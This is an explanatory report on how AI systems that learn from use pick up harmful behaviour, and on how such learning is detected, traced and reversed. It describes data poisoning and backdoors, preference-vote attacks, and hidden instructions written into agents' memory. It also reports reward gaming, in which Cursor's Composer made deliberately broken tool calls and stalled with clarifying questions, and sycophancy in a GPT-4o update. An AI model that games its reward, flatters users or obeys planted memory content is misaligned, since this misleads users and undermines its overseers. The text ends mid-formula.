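# Detecting, tracing and reversing harmful learning in AI systems that update from interaction

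## What is harmful learning from interaction?

Learning from interaction is any lasting change in a deployed AI system caused by its use. A chatbot that stores a customer's address for next week's conversation has learned in this sense, and so has a coding model whose developer retrains it on suggestions that programmers accepted. Such learning is harmful when it makes the system's answers or actions false, unsafe or otherwise worse, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers usually call the wider subject continual learning.

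In the standard picture, a language model does not change while people use it. It produces text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer fixes the weights before testing, and users then talk to the same model that was tested. In this picture, a user's correction does not change the model. The developer may collect such feedback and train a later version on it, but safety test results stay valid until that version comes out. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that this picture is already out of date because products now combine frozen models with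 software that carries information from one conversation to the next.

### The update loop

Systems that learn from use all run some version of one loop. The system acts, for instance by answering a question. A person or the environment reacts: the customer corrects the answer, accepts it or leaves, or a program that the system called returns an error. A rule selects what to keep from the exchange. The selected material changes the system's state, and the new state shapes the next answer. In symbols:

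S(t+1) = U(S(t), D(t))

S(t) is the state at step t, which is everything in the system that can affect an answer, namely its weights, stored records and any text in its context. D(t) is the data that the selection rule kept from step t, which may include the user's words, the system's answer and the user's reaction. U is the update rule, which turns S(t) and D(t) into the next state, S(t+1). U can be as simple as adding a line to a file. When U changes the weights, it is usually a step of gradient descent, which calculates the small adjustment to each weight that would make the approved answers more likely, then applies all the adjustments together.

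Pacchiardi and colleagues use nearly the same formalism. They write the state as z, and the system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). A frozen system is the special case in which z never changes, so the distribution of answers depends only on x. When z changes, the distribution of answers to the same question can change from one day to the next, and two copies of one product come to behave differently as they interact with different users.

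The data also depend on the system's state. The system's answers affect what the user says next, and an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) partly chooses its own inputs when it decides which page to open. An error can therefore produce data that seem to support it. If a support assistant gives out a wrong telephone number, the customer thanks it and leaves to make the call, so the recorded conversation is short and the customer appears satisfied.

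### Where a change can live

Suppose a retailer's support assistant picks up a false number for the company's helpline. The consequences depend heavily on where the system stores it.

| Place of the change | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Readable as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary carried forward within one task | Until the task or session ends | The user of that session | Yes |
| Memory store | Until someone deletes or overwrites the record | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Usually |
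| Weights, of the whole model or an adapter | Until the developer retrains, replaces or removes them | Everyone whom those weights serve | No |

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task outgrows this window, some systems summarize events so far and continue from the summary. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) mentions that Anthropic's Claude does this in long sessions. If a customer brings up the false number early on, the summary may keep the number but omit that it came from a customer. An hour later, the assistant repeats it as company information. The error disappears when the session ends, so it is a borderline case of "lasting", but it matters because the summary can be used to create something more durable.

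A memory store consists of text or records that the system keeps outside the weights and retrieves in later sessions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's memory of its users as a separate database that the model consults as it would a web link or an attached file, while its weights stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues put other methods in the same class, including files that agents edit themselves and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and places what it finds in the context window. A false number in one customer's memory misleads that customer in every later session, and one in a store shared by all the retailer's assistants misleads everyone who asks. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an early case of such sharing, in which several copies of the coding agent Claude Code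 work from one instruction file. An operator can search a text store for the number and delete it, but the assistant may already have copied it into a reply template or a note on "known contact details".

Now suppose the retailer retrains the assistant on conversations that customers rated highly, and some of these contain the number. Training makes small changes to a great many weights, and the model then produces the number when a question calls for it, though perhaps only under some wordings. The model has no separate entry for the number, and deleting the old conversations doesn't change the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to perform reliably.

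A developer can confine the change to an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the base model stays frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and reports that one adapter needs about as much memory as a short phone video. If the retailer has its own adapter, the false number reaches only that retailer's customers, and the developer can remove the adapter. Removing it also discards everything else the adapter learned. The adapter's weights are also no easier to interpret than the base model's.

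These divisions are less sharp than they look in a table. The essay on continual learning and alignment treats readability as a matter of degree, because researchers may be able to interpret some changes to weights, while a memory store could hold numerical codes that no person can read. It favors text because a filter can then inspect what the system retained as well as what it saw. But it also warns that an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files can copy them much more easily than it could copy a model's weights.

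### Which systems learn from use in late 2026

AI systems usually learn from interaction through memory. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude carry information about a user into new sessions, and coding agents routinely use instruction files that persist across sessions.

Periodic retraining on usage data is also an established practice. Cursor, which makes a widely used programming tool, built the July 2026 model Grok 4.5 with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It reported that the training data included trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of Cursor data, some of it user interactions. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from continual learning because a developer decides on each one. That suits their purpose of testing systems that change unattended, but it is too narrow for a study of harm, since a mistake common among users can enter a yearly release as well as an hourly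 one.

When companies describe using feedback, they often claim less than they seem to. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes work on the models behind its Copilot assistant as "driven by developer feedback", which could equally mean that engineers read complaints or that a model trained on them. In July, Musk promised that users would notice weekly improvement in the usefulness of the "harness", the software around the model, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. That promise is not evidence that the model trains on users every week.

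The clearest public examples of weight updates within hours come from Cursor. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) and gather the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports new checkpoints of Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, as often as every five hours. Both accounts predate SpaceX's purchase of the company in August 2026. The product became Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

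Smaller firms now sell learning from use as a service. Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, has a platform that gathers data on how well a customer's open model performs at work and retrains the model automatically, Inc. Russia reports. Clients including Harvey and Rogo use it to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders say that people keep control of the process. Devotion AI Labs is instead developing a second model that continuously learns how an organisation works and rewrites each request before passing it to the unchanged large model, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). A firm's system could therefore keep learning even if its frontier model is frozen.

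No frontier laboratory appears to update the weights of a general-purpose model continuously from interactions with users. Wilf-Townsend said so without qualification in December 2025, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Transformer gave the same account in early 2026. There is less evidence for the months since then. Tech.eu wrote in December 2026 that the reasoning models firms use do not learn continuously, but it did so in a profile of a start-up whose business depends on that limitation. Developers also disclose little about how often they change their models, so the lack of reports of continuous updating is weaker evidence that it isn't happening than it would otherwise be.

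Research is moving towards such updates. On 27 October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method that gives a model a scheduled "sleep". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model takes in new material while awake and holds it in short-term components. During sleep it stops taking input, transfers the material into newly opened weights, and then trains on examples it generates itself. In a test on a sequence of unfamiliar languages, the model learned each new language with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The method is published research, not a shipped product, but if a company shipped it, a false telephone number could pass from a conversation into the weights without any developer choosing to train on it.

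### Kinds of harm and their sources

The helpline number is a false fact. A false rule does more damage because it produces false facts. For example, an assistant might learn that customers' reports of new numbers override the company's website. Deleting one number would not remove that rule. A bad habit is a way of acting that nobody has to have stated, such as giving out contact details without checking them because customers reward quick replies. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 over a habit of this kind, excessive flattery.

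Gradual drift is harder to see, since each step may look reasonable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests about security flaws. Users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. Its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and nothing protects it from later updates.

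Learning can also cause harm in situations very different from the ones it came from. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that was rewarded by its developer for a "Nerdy" personality and increasingly tended to mention goblins. More seriously, they cite work in which training on specific misbehaviour led to misbehaviour in much broader contexts. New training can also overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These cases come from deliberate training runs, so they show that weight updates can have these effects, but not how often learning in deployment will.

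The best-known source of bad data is poisoning, in which someone deliberately supplies data so that a system learns something harmful. Users did roughly this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A poisoner may try to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. For example, an assistant could give the correct helpline number to everyone except customers who mention one product, and a routine test that didn't mention the product would find nothing wrong.

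Most users don't intend fraud, but they can still teach the system the same false digits. One customer might misread the number from a letter. Another might approve a wrong answer because it was prompt and polite, with no way to check whether it was right. The system can also introduce the error itself by guessing a number, saving the guess and later retrieving it as a record. A filter for malicious input would miss all of these cases, although the resulting state may be identical to the one a fraudster wanted.

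### Prevention, detection, tracing and reversal

Prevention means keeping harmful data from changing the state. A defender can filter D(t) with a gate, which is a test that an item must pass before the system learns it, or choose an update rule U that limits how far any single item can move the state. For the helpline, a gate might check any new number against the company's own directory.

Detection means noticing that S(t) has become worse. To detect a wrong helpline number, someone has to ask the assistant for the number and know the right answer. This is easy for a helpline number but much harder for a habit or a slow drift.

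Tracing means finding the data the system learned the harmful behaviour from. It relies on provenance, the record of where an item came from and what the system derived from it. With good provenance, an operator can follow the false number from a reply template back to a summary, and from there to one conversation. A model's weights don't include such a record. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that when a model that learns in deployment causes harm, the cause may lie in the original training, in later learning, or in the interaction between them.

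Reversal means removing the harm, and limitation means bounding the damage when removal is impossible or has to wait. In a memory store, reversal may only require deleting a record and its copies. For weights, operators can use unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model behave as if chosen data had never been used, or rollback, which restores an earlier checkpoint. Rollback can work without tracing because the operator only needs to know when the harm began, not which item caused it. However, it also removes everything useful the system has learned since that checkpoint.

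## How does ordinary use teach a system something harmful?

An update rule can't directly measure whether an answer was true or useful. It relies on substitutes, such as a vote, a word of thanks, an edit that a programmer kept, or a request to remember something. Companies use these signals because they usually accompany good answers, but the system can learn something harmful when they accompany bad ones. That can happen because a user is hostile, a sincere user can't check the answer, the developer's reward leaves something out, or the assistant saves a stranger's text as if its own user had written it.

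### Hostile feedback

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours the account was repeating racially and politically charged posts, and that it eventually generated its own. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" (quoted in Durusau, 2016, *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*). He said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. Tay is a weaker example of users corrupting a system than its fame suggests, because a bot can repeat a message without learning from it. Only the posts that Tay generated itself point to a lasting change.

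Today's chat products give users less control over the training data. A user can write a prompt and press thumbs up or thumbs down, but the model writes the answer that enters the training data, so nobody can vote for a sentence that the model never produces. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this limit makes the system safe. The attacker in the paper can write prompts and vote on the answers but has no access to the training data or the weights, and the attacker's votes are mixed with ordinary feedback from other people. The experiments used two open models with 7 billion weights each, and the main results are for one of them, Zephyr-7B-beta.

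A vote can change a factual answer because a language model draws its answers from a probability distribution, in which a false one may have a fair chance if the prompt invites it. Preference tuning, which is training on the answers people liked or disliked, changes those probabilities. The study's main method, KTO, learns from single votes and scores each answer y to a prompt x as follows:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

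Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it. The score r is positive when training has made the answer y more likely. An upvote raises r and a downvote lowers it, relative to the model's overall drift from the frozen copy. The formula doesn't depend on whether y is true. If a customer upvotes a wrong helpline number, the method makes that number more likely, just as it would the right one.

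How much a vote changes the model depends on how likely the model already is to give that answer. In the simplest case, the model can give only a true answer or a false one, and p is the probability of the false one. The model calculates p from a numerical score for each answer, and the slope of log p with respect to the false answer's score is 1 − p. When p is 0.99, an upvote for the false answer changes almost nothing because there is hardly any probability left to gain. An upvote would have a strong effect when p is 0.01, but the user would rarely get to cast one because the false answer would appear only once in a hundred attempts. Votes therefore change the model most when both answers are reasonably likely. Hillel and colleagues used prompts that put the model in roughly that state. To check whether a much stronger model could be in that state, they tested GPT-5, which gave the false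 answer 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on the results.

The votes are on answers to unusual prompts, but the harm would come when someone else asks an ordinary question. Because the same weights produce both answers, making a false sentence more likely in one context may make it more likely in others. The formula doesn't guarantee this effect, so it has to be measured.

Hillel and colleagues first measured how far preference tuning could change the facts a model states if the attacker had every advantage. They put false answers directly into the training set, which an ordinary user cannot do, and these made up 10% of its 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones, while its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference tuning can therefore change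 facts as well as tone and style, contrary to a common belief. But these rates are an upper bound and do not measure what an ordinary user's votes can achieve.

With votes alone, the results were weaker and depended on what the attacker wanted the model to learn.

| What the votes favoured | False or unsafe option chosen in multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% to 65%, from 5% before | Model kept its original answer at ordinary volumes |
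| False financial news | 81%, from 34% before | Model kept its original answer at ordinary volumes |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% insecure |

The multiple-choice figures are less alarming than they look because each question had only two options. A model that picks the false one 51% of the time has lost its preference for the truth but hasn't gained one for the falsehood. Open-ended questions are closer to real use, and there the invented animal and the false news had no effect in training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false answers reached 16%. Insecure code was different in that the model already knew how to write it, so the votes only had to make it the default. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than making a model assert something its earlier training contradicts.

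In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time when the poisoned examples were diluted with 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback pushes it in many unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them. If this holds at commercial scale, a large user base offers less protection than one would expect.

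The paper's figures for the attack are much lower under DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They are 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, although the paper claims that the attack works comparably. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that open models lack. The study provides good evidence that one person's votes can shift a model between answers it might already give, but only weak evidence that they can teach it a new fact in ordinary conversation.

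### Sincere feedback from people who cannot check

Hostile users are rare, but many users politely thank an assistant for a failed attempt. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when a system learns from such reactions every night. A small model with a LoRA adapter carried out 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well, and the adapter trained on those attempts overnight. The study included 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls "lives". Most lasted two weeks, and some lasted a year.

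Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for and buys a product. The model's score on held-out shopping tasks began at about 13 out of 100. The judges differed in what they could see.

| Judge | What it went by | Mean score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The verdict the simulated user meant to give, read without error | 41.6 |
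| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23.1 |
| A separate, frozen model | The user's request, next move and words | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 in three successive versions |
| None (no learning) | | 14.2 |

When the model judged itself, it improved quickly and then got worse. Its mean score was 55 after a week, close to the 62 it reached when judged by the true outcome, but by day 14 every run scored lower than it had on day 7. Five year-long runs in which the model also received the user's words ended at an average of 5, below where they began. None of four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, stopped the decline.

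The separate judge's weights never changed, so it could not drift along with the learner, but it could still misread people. Its first version faced a user who reacted plainly to each outcome. The second faced users who behaved more like real people, and three of its five lives collapsed after a single night. In one of them, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5. The model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the exchange its highest score. Each of the collapsed lives had learned from one to three such polite farewells.

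Kongsilp built the third version to check first whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five lives were between 53 and 60 on day 14, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong, but there were only about two a day. The study doesn't establish why they fell, but it shows that keeping failures out was not enough by itself.

Across 97 of the two-week lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean they always did). Kongsilp calls this result partly circular, since a life that has already collapsed produces only failures for its judge to accept. Differences between judges also account for much of the correlation, which weakens to −0.61 without the lives that learned from the true outcome.

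The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the lives were then at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with the separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended with scores of at least 28, and the one that ended lower never learned anything. Early lessons were so few that one bad example could make up most of a night's training.

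In WebShop, the user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent failed to complete the task, but the customer replied that this was perfect. The judge correctly read the thanks as sincere, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. A judge that read reactions better would not have solved this, because customers who did not know the agent had failed could not reveal it in their replies.

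Over 30 days of this training, the larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion weights, went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Bad lessons cannot account for the whole fall, because the same model also dropped to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three lives in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The clearest contrast was in airline tasks, where learning from true successes raised the score from 28% to 35% and learning from thanks cut it from 25% to 2%.

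These are small models with simulated users, and most of what they learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase before running out of steps. A large model with subtler skills may not collapse as quickly. But uninformed approval is a problem at any model size. A customer who thanks a retailer's assistant for the wrong helpline number, like the airline customer, doesn't know the answer is wrong.

### A reward that leaves something out

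Feedback can also mislead even when users know what they think of an answer. They may like something that is bad for them, or the developer may measure the wrong part of their reaction. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case in a major product.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process in which a model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together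 they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, training favours the candid reply. If user approval then counts for 40% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours flattery. This can happen even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose and most user ratings are sensible.

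OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the resulting model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's standard tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing what that reward had missed.

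OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a forum copy of the statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

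OpenAI's account is candid but leaves the cause partly uncertain. The company changed several things at once and said only that each "may have played a part", so the case doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone produced the flattery. Still, this harmful habit passed every formal check at a well-resourced laboratory that had already discussed the risk.

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, through a much faster version of the loop. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The company reports modest gains, with agents' edits staying in the code 2.28% more often and users sending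 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Cursor also reports two cases in which Composer learned to exploit a gap in the reward. In one, it learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to do things such as read a file or run a command, and a malformed call fails. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained these broken calls. Suppose a successful task earns +1 and a failed one −1. If Composer succeeds with probability p, a genuine attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. A broken call therefore earns more on average whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

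Users did nothing wrong in the other case either, but it was harder to spot because the behaviour seemed polite. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Programmers want such questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually make editing the better choice again, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

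Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use is safer than simulation in one respect. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will complain. They add that the reward must capture what users want. Feedback from programmers may meet that condition better than feedback from people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice, since programmers are unlikely to approve of code that doesn't run. But insecure code can still run, and a programmer who keeps an unsafe line because it works sends the same signal as one who keeps a sound line. The study of hostile votes found that insecure code was the easiest thing to teach.

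### Writes to memory

A system with a memory store can pick up something harmful without any training, just by saving one bad sentence. Microsoft (2026) documented companies trying to exploit this for advertising. Their websites had buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, it would store the advertisement as one of its user's preferences.

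In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor. Free tools had made the technique easy to adopt. The findings show that ordinary firms have a motive to write to other people's assistants, but not how often they succeed, because Microsoft did not count how many assistants stored the message or later acted on it. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked on its own Copilot.

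An agent can also save things to memory without an explicit request. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways that content enters memory. An agent may save something because a text contains an instruction to save it, or because its standing instructions are to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also do so when it condenses a long session into a summary, or when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases the model selects what to keep, so a false statement can enter memory without containing a command. In September 2026 OpenAI reported unauthorised instructions in summaries that its models had written.

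Dash and colleagues tested two open agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same underlying model and 3,240 test cases. They planted hostile text in material that the agent read during a task, checked whether the agent saved its content to memory, and then opened a new session to see whether it affected the agent. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34% of cases on average and Hermes in 67%. Of the stored items, 17% influenced OpenClaw's later behaviour and 65% influenced Hermes's. Attacks succeeded at both stages about 5% of the time against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.

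The difference arises because Hermes is designed to save more readily and to load its memory into every new session automatically, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it runs a search. Saving readily and loading automatically help an agent remember its user's affairs, but they also make it easy to mislead. The gap between the two agents was largest for plausible false facts presented without any instruction, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%.

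Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single piece of hostile text for longer. They built 155 sequences of tasks, some with as many as 60 sessions, and ran them with five memory systems. The text appeared once, attached to a tool's output, usually in the first session. The attacker did nothing more, so any later effect had to come through memory. The table gives the results for hostile text that nobody had tuned to the memory system. Its last column comes from separate runs in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

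| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, memory already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 5.3% |

Whether a system stores hostile text is a poor predictor of how many later tasks the text affects, because the system must also retrieve it and the agent must act on it. A-MEM retrieved the text in 90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on 23% of those retrievals, so the text affected 21% of tasks. Graphiti stored the text almost every time, but its searches return short statements about how things are related, and these often left out the hostile part. Mem0 extracts facts from each session before saving anything, and this step lost the text in many runs.

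Agents could also create more copies of the text. When an agent retrieved the instruction and followed it, the record of that session went into memory too, so memory then held both the original and what looked like a precedent for following it. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems.

The attack affected a larger share of later tasks in every memory system when Yang and colleagues had a language model revise the hostile text over several rounds, using a description of each system and the results of trial runs. With Letta, the share rose from 15% to 46%.

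Laboratory conditions favour the attacker. The agent is certain to meet the hostile text, and in most runs its memory is empty at that point. A real assistant's memory holds months of its user's affairs, and a planted sentence must compete with them for retrieval. The last column of the table reflects this only partly, because those runs also mixed tasks from four kinds of work. Yang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using the same mixed tasks with and without earlier conversations in memory. In every system, the effect was weaker when memory held earlier conversations. Letta retrieved the text in 56% of later sessions when its memory started empty and in 8% when it didn't.

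A low rate per task can still affect many runs. In the runs with earlier conversations, Memora was affected in only about one later task in twenty, but 45% of its runs contained at least one affected task. Some simplifications in these studies also make the attack harder. Yang and colleagues inserted the text only once, while a company that puts a button on every page of its website gets a new chance with each visitor who clicks. In their email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, a warning that a real web page wouldn't carry.

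## Can any learner guarantee that bad data will not change it?

The attacks described so far succeeded against particular systems, and a better design might have stopped some of them. But learning theorists have shown that no learner, however well designed, can guarantee a correct answer from data alone if an attacker can match the honest evidence on a question. Narrower guarantees are possible under assumptions about the attacker, the honest data, or the kind of rule to be learned.

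### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a retailer has changed its helpline number, and its assistant must learn from conversations whether the new number ends in 01 or 02. A share p of honest conversations mention the number, always correctly. An attacker writes a share η of all conversations and always gives the wrong number. The assistant then receives the following mixture:

| Content of the conversation | Share if 01 is correct | Share if 02 is correct |
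|---|---|---|
| Something else | (1 − η)(1 − p) | (1 − η)(1 − p) |
| "It ends in 01" | (1 − η)p | η |
| "It ends in 02" | η | (1 − η)p |

The two columns are identical when η = (1 − η)p, or p = η/(1 − η). If p is smaller, the attacker can fill the spare conversations with honest material, which makes the columns identical again. The attack therefore works whenever p ≤ η/(1 − η).

When the columns match, the assistant receives the same data in both worlds. If its method picks 01 with probability q, it does so in both, so it is right with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other. In at least one of them, it is wrong at least half the time. Neither more conversations nor a better algorithm would help, because the proportions in the data would still be the same in both worlds.

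Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the general result that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the hostile share of its data is below ε/(1 + ε). This is the condition above, rearranged, when the disputed claim makes up a share ε of cases, just enough to break the limit if the learner gets them wrong. For 90% accuracy, the hostile share must be below about 9.1%. The theorem essentially requires only that some of the rules the learner is choosing between agree on one case and disagree on another. The original proof gives the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves the result with a single mixed stream, which is closer to the helpline case.

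Kearns and Li also show that when the set of possible rules is finite and the hostile share is below a quarter of the allowed error rate ε, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample will very probably reach the desired accuracy. For 90% accuracy, this result applies when the hostile share is below 2.5%. Finding the rule may take an impractical amount of computation, but the data contain enough information to learn from.

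### Why rare facts are the weak point

If 10% of the data is hostile, the attacker can cast doubt on a claim that appears in about 11% of the honest data. In 1,000 conversations, for example, the attacker writes 100 and honest customers write 900, of which 100 state the claim. The assistant then sees 100 conversations supporting each version.

Few individual facts make up 11% of the data, and an attacker needs far less hostile data to corrupt a rarer one. Suppose the helpline number appears in 0.1% of honest conversations. A million honest conversations then include 1,000 correct mentions, which an attacker can match with 1,000 hostile conversations, just under 0.1% of the total. The other 999,000 honest conversations don't help because they don't mention the number.

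A guarantee of high average accuracy can be of little use to the person affected by an error. A learner that is right 99.9% of the time may still give the wrong helpline number to everyone who asks, if those questions are a small enough share of the total. Many of the things an assistant learns from use are similarly rare, such as one firm's contact details or one customer's preferences. A personal memory store may hold no honest record on the subject, so that a single planted sentence is the only evidence.

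Accidental errors do much less damage, even in large numbers. Suppose each label in the training data is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. If a rule's true error rate is R, Diochnos shows that it disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

η + (1 − 2η)R

As long as η, the fraction of wrong labels, is below one half, a more accurate rule still disagrees with the labels less often. With 40% of labels wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule that errs 10% of the time disagrees with 42%. The learner can still find the better rule, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2, and the sample size in the standard guarantee grows 25-fold. Random errors are spread over every subject, so most labels on each subject are still correct.

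Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change labels only on randomly selected examples, and finds that learning under this adversary needs no more data than learning under random errors. Much of a poisoner's power therefore comes from choosing which examples to corrupt. Users of a deployed assistant can make that choice because they decide what to write about.

The two-worlds argument applies only when the learner has no information beyond the mixture. If the assistant can look up the number in a company directory that the attacker cannot edit, it can tell the two worlds apart, and one trusted entry can outweigh 1,000 hostile conversations. Reliable provenance would have a similar effect if it showed that all the claims for 02 came from one new account. η counts only the hostile data that the learner cannot tell from honest data, so a good gate can make η smaller than the share the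 attacker sent.

### When the attacker knows the question

Kearns and Li's attacker wants to raise the learner's overall error rate. Someone who wants an assistant to recommend one company has a narrower aim and can concentrate on it, which theorists call targeted poisoning. The attacker sees the training data and the question the learner will face, then replaces up to a share η of the examples. The error rate in this setting is the probability that the attacker can make the learner get a randomly chosen question wrong. It counts every question the attacker could make the learner get wrong by targeting it alone, even though the attacker could not cause all those errors at once.

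Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found the best achievable error rate when some rule in the learner's set fits the honest data perfectly. Up to a constant factor, it is

d × η

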